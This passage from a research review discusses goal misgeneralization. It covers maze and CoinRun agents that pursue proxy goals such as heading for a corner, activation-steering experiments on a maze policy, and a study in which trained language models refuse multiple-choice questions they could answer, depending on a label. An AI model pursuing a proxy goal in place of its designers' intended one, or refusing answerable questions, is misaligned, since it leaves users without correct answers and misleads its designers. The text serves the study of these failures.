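The background probably matters too. On black, a red line is visible only in the red channel and a green line only in the green channel, so an agent that relies on one channel can miss an object. Brown and Young's floor can't have been black, because the walls and some goals were black. On a white or gray floor, a red cross and a blue cross both look like dark crosses in the green channel. A network that has learned to find one would then find the other, and its behavior would look like a preference for shape.

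The networks also differed, with Ramanauskas and Şimşek using IMPALA and Brown and Young using a version of Nature-CNN with 4.8 million parameters. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so this reconciliation is an inference. It fits the finding that agents chose a green line over a yellow gem, which suggests that shape mattered in the color study too.

### One network with two goals

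An agent may also pursue different goals in different situations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its 100,000 training levels, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region.

The researchers tested the agent with the cheese outside that region. They looked at about 5,200 mazes in which the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and usually headed for the corner in the rest.

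The agent's choice was partly predictable. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the top-right corner and close to the fork, both in steps and in a straight line. The distance from the corner mattered most, since leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%. Leaving out either of the other distances lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

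The straight-line distance to the cheese seems to affect where the agent goes, though only the number of steps would matter if its goal were just to reach the cheese. This suggests that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to go toward it, although the effect on the predictions is small.

Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of 128 channels about halfway through the network were active at the place in the grid where the cheese was. To test whether the agent uses this information, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

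Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations was also often enough to send the agent to the corresponding spot in the maze, even past the real cheese. This didn't work well for spots far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more reliably than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must detect cheese too.

These edits show that the maze network represents the cheese and uses that information to decide where to go. Such evidence is missing for the coin feature in CoinRun. When the agent heads for the corner anyway, it probably detects the cheese but gives the corner more weight.

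Whether this agent appears to pursue the cheese or the corner therefore depends on where the cheese is. An experimenter who put the cheese just outside the training region would conclude that the agent seeks cheese, and one who put it in the opposite corner would conclude that it seeks the top right. The size of the training region also matters, since agents trained with the cheese in a 1×1 or 2×2 region didn't go for cheese outside the 5×5 region at all.

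### Does a wider network learn a different goal?

A limited search found no game experiment that varied network width and measured which goal the agent pursued. However, the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied learned a proxy goal even though it is four times the standard width, with 128 channels in the layer they studied compared with 32 in the standard IMPALA network. Without narrow networks trained in the same way, we can't tell whether extra width makes this more or less likely.

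*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) compares a larger and a smaller network in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The larger one generalized better at every training-set size. But the networks differed in their number of layers and in how often they repeated their computation at each step, not in width, and the comparison measured their skill at the game rather than which goals they had learned.

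There are arguments in each direction. None of them has been tested by changing the width and moving the goal:

| Possible effect of width | Reasoning | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps | The network detects the coin better | Conjecture |
| Helps | The agent gets closer to the best possible reward, so rare failures count for more | Conjecture, based on Theorem 1 |
| Hurts | The network memorizes the few levels where the proxy fails | Conjecture |
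| Does nothing | Both goals earn the same reward at any width | The equal reward follows from the definitions, but the lack of an effect is a conjecture |

Better detection can't fully explain which goal the agent pursues, because the maze network detects the cheese and still often goes to the corner. Detection could still help if cheese attracts the agent only when it is nearby, since a network that recognizes cheese from farther away might go for it more often.

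The argument about rare failures applies only if some training levels have moved coins. A narrow network might never learn to solve the last 1% of levels, and ignoring a few moved coins would then hardly affect its score. A wider network that solves almost every other level would gain more from learning to go for the moved coins.

The memorization argument also applies only if some levels have moved coins. With only 10 such levels, a wider network might have more room to store a separate route for each. But in the Procgen width experiment, wider networks overfit less, which makes such memorization less likely. That experiment tested skill on ordinary levels, so it doesn't settle what happens with rare exceptions.

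If the coin is always at the end of the level in training, going for the coin and going for the end of the level earn the same reward at every network width. Width could still affect which goal the network learns by changing its inductive bias. A wider layer is more likely to start with a filter that responds to coins, but also with one that responds to the wall at the end of the level, and even a small early advantage for one of them can grow during training. Nobody knows which filter would matter more.

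Because of differences between seeds, an experiment would need many agents. If 60% of narrow agents and 80% of wide agents learned to go for the coin, experimenters would need about 80 agents of each width to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Procgen width experiment had three repeats.

### Pooling and location

Impoola's higher scores come from global average pooling, which discards position and so could in principle make a location proxy harder to learn. The Impoola experiments didn't test this, because they never moved a goal from its usual place.

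Pooling would be more likely to help in the cheese mazes than in CoinRun. The whole maze is on the screen, so "go to the top right" depends on where the mouse is in the image. In CoinRun, the camera follows the player and "move right" doesn't require knowing any position, so an agent with pooling could learn that proxy as easily as one without it. Even in the mazes, pooling might not help, because the convolutional layers before it can detect the maze's outer edge and pass that information on.

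### Larger language models

Language models vary much more in size than Procgen agents do, but there is also little evidence about how size affects their goals. A limited search, which didn't cover related problems such as sycophancy, found one experiment that compared sizes.

In that experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately gave language models two policies, named Alice and Bob. Each multiple-choice question carried a label, A or B. Alice answered correctly when the label was A and refused when it was B, and Bob did the reverse. After training on 1,500 examples, a model with 1 billion parameters acted as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

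The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers. It came to act as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labeled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labeled B, although the questions were the same and it still had the knowledge to answer them under either label.

The researchers found the same pattern in models with 1.5, 3 and 27 billion parameters, so a larger model doesn't automatically avoid the problem. But they had put both policies into the models, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are more or less likely to develop such policies on their own. Alice also earned more reward than Bob on the training questions, so the reward determined which policy training favored, which it can't do when two goals earn the same reward.

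*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a less artificial example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When the researchers gave Gopher an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. It had apparently learned to always ask something first. The researchers didn't compare Gopher with a smaller model, so the example shows only that a very large model can make this kind of mistake.

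Even if size doesn't change which goal a system learns, it may change how much a wrong goal matters. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between what training measures and what its designers want. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that capability could also help correct the goal, because a more capable adversary in their regret-based training should be better at finding rare levels that expose a proxy goal. Neither prediction comes from an experiment that varied model size.
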